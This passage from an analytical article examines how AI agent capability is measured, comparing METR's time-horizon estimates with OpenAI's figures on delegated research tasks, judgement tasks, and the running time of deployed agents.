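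Real requests can also be impossible, ambiguous or blocked by a broken tool, whereas METR repairs or removes faulty tasks. This has a much larger effect at 80% success than at 50%. Suppose that 15% of delegated tasks are impossible for any agent. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must pass 94% of the possible ones. With b = 1, this requirement cuts its 80% time horizon to a quarter, but its 50% time horizon falls by only 30%. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for such tasks, so his 16 minutes depends on how many he assumed there were. (It matches the 16 minutes in the table only by coincidence, because the table uses unadjusted rates.)

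His claim about growth also depends on the success level. He finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The table shows the same pattern from March, with the 80% horizon rising only three minutes. But the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's four. The curve became flatter, as it would if agents had improved mainly on long tasks but kept failing short ones for reasons that better models don't fix. This explanation is uncertain because the 80% figures are extrapolated from only two bands, both well above 16 minutes.

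So Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an employee's work. The OpenAI figures imply a time horizon of about two hours even at 50% success, while METR's update gives a working week for recent models. The OpenAI figures do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, or that progress at work has stalled. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

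A direct test would give the same tasks both kinds of label. OpenAI could draw a random sample of delegated tasks, remove the impossible ones, and time how long a regular researcher and a skilled newcomer each take to complete them. Reviewers could then judge all the work by one standard, without knowing who did it. This would be expensive, but it would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the tasks.

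### Tasks that call for judgement

In its November 2026 update, METR tries to assess work that automatic scoring leaves out, such as deciding which research idea is worth pursuing long before anyone can check the result. None of the evaluations that models designed for the update was useful to METR's staff, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without METR wanting to use it.

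The task of grading philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people, probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset that tests reasoning about concepts. METR (2026) had already included this task among the five it used to test Opus 5.5 before release in September, during ten working days of access to the model.

Results like these don't fit easily on a chart of time horizons. An evaluation design has no correct answer, and the time a person spends on one is a poor guide to its quality. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement, but evaluators can't tell whether it equals one doubling of the time horizon or five. Human scorers are also slow and may disagree, so evaluators can use fewer such tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

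The judgement tasks show that an agent with a long time horizon on software tasks can still perform poorly on other parts of a researcher's job. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers similarly said that agents still lack "research taste" and produce low-quality output that needs close review. They credited people with most of the central ideas behind the models released in September and November, though some described developing ideas for the later model in conversation with an agent.

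### How long deployed agents run

The running time of agents in everyday use can be measured without time or outcome labels, so it might seem a more direct measure. According to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher every calendar day by October, 11 times as much as in May.

These figures don't show how long any single agent worked. The total of 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours, which could come from two agents running almost around the clock, 16 agents running for just under three hours each, or 90 runs of half an hour. Two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest times, so running more agents in parallel probably accounts for much of the growth.

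Even the length of single runs would reflect people's choices as much as agents' abilities. A user decides how large a job to assign, whether the agent must ask permission before it acts, and when to interrupt it. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and an outside company paying those prices would probably end unpromising runs sooner.

Longer runs can also indicate worse performance. An agent that keeps repeating a failed repair runs longer than one that gets it right at once, and a better model may finish the same job in half the time. The 30-hour session in which Claude built a chat application was an achievement because it ended with a working program. We can't infer the length of task an agent can complete from the hours it spent unless we also know what it was asked to do and whether it succeeded.
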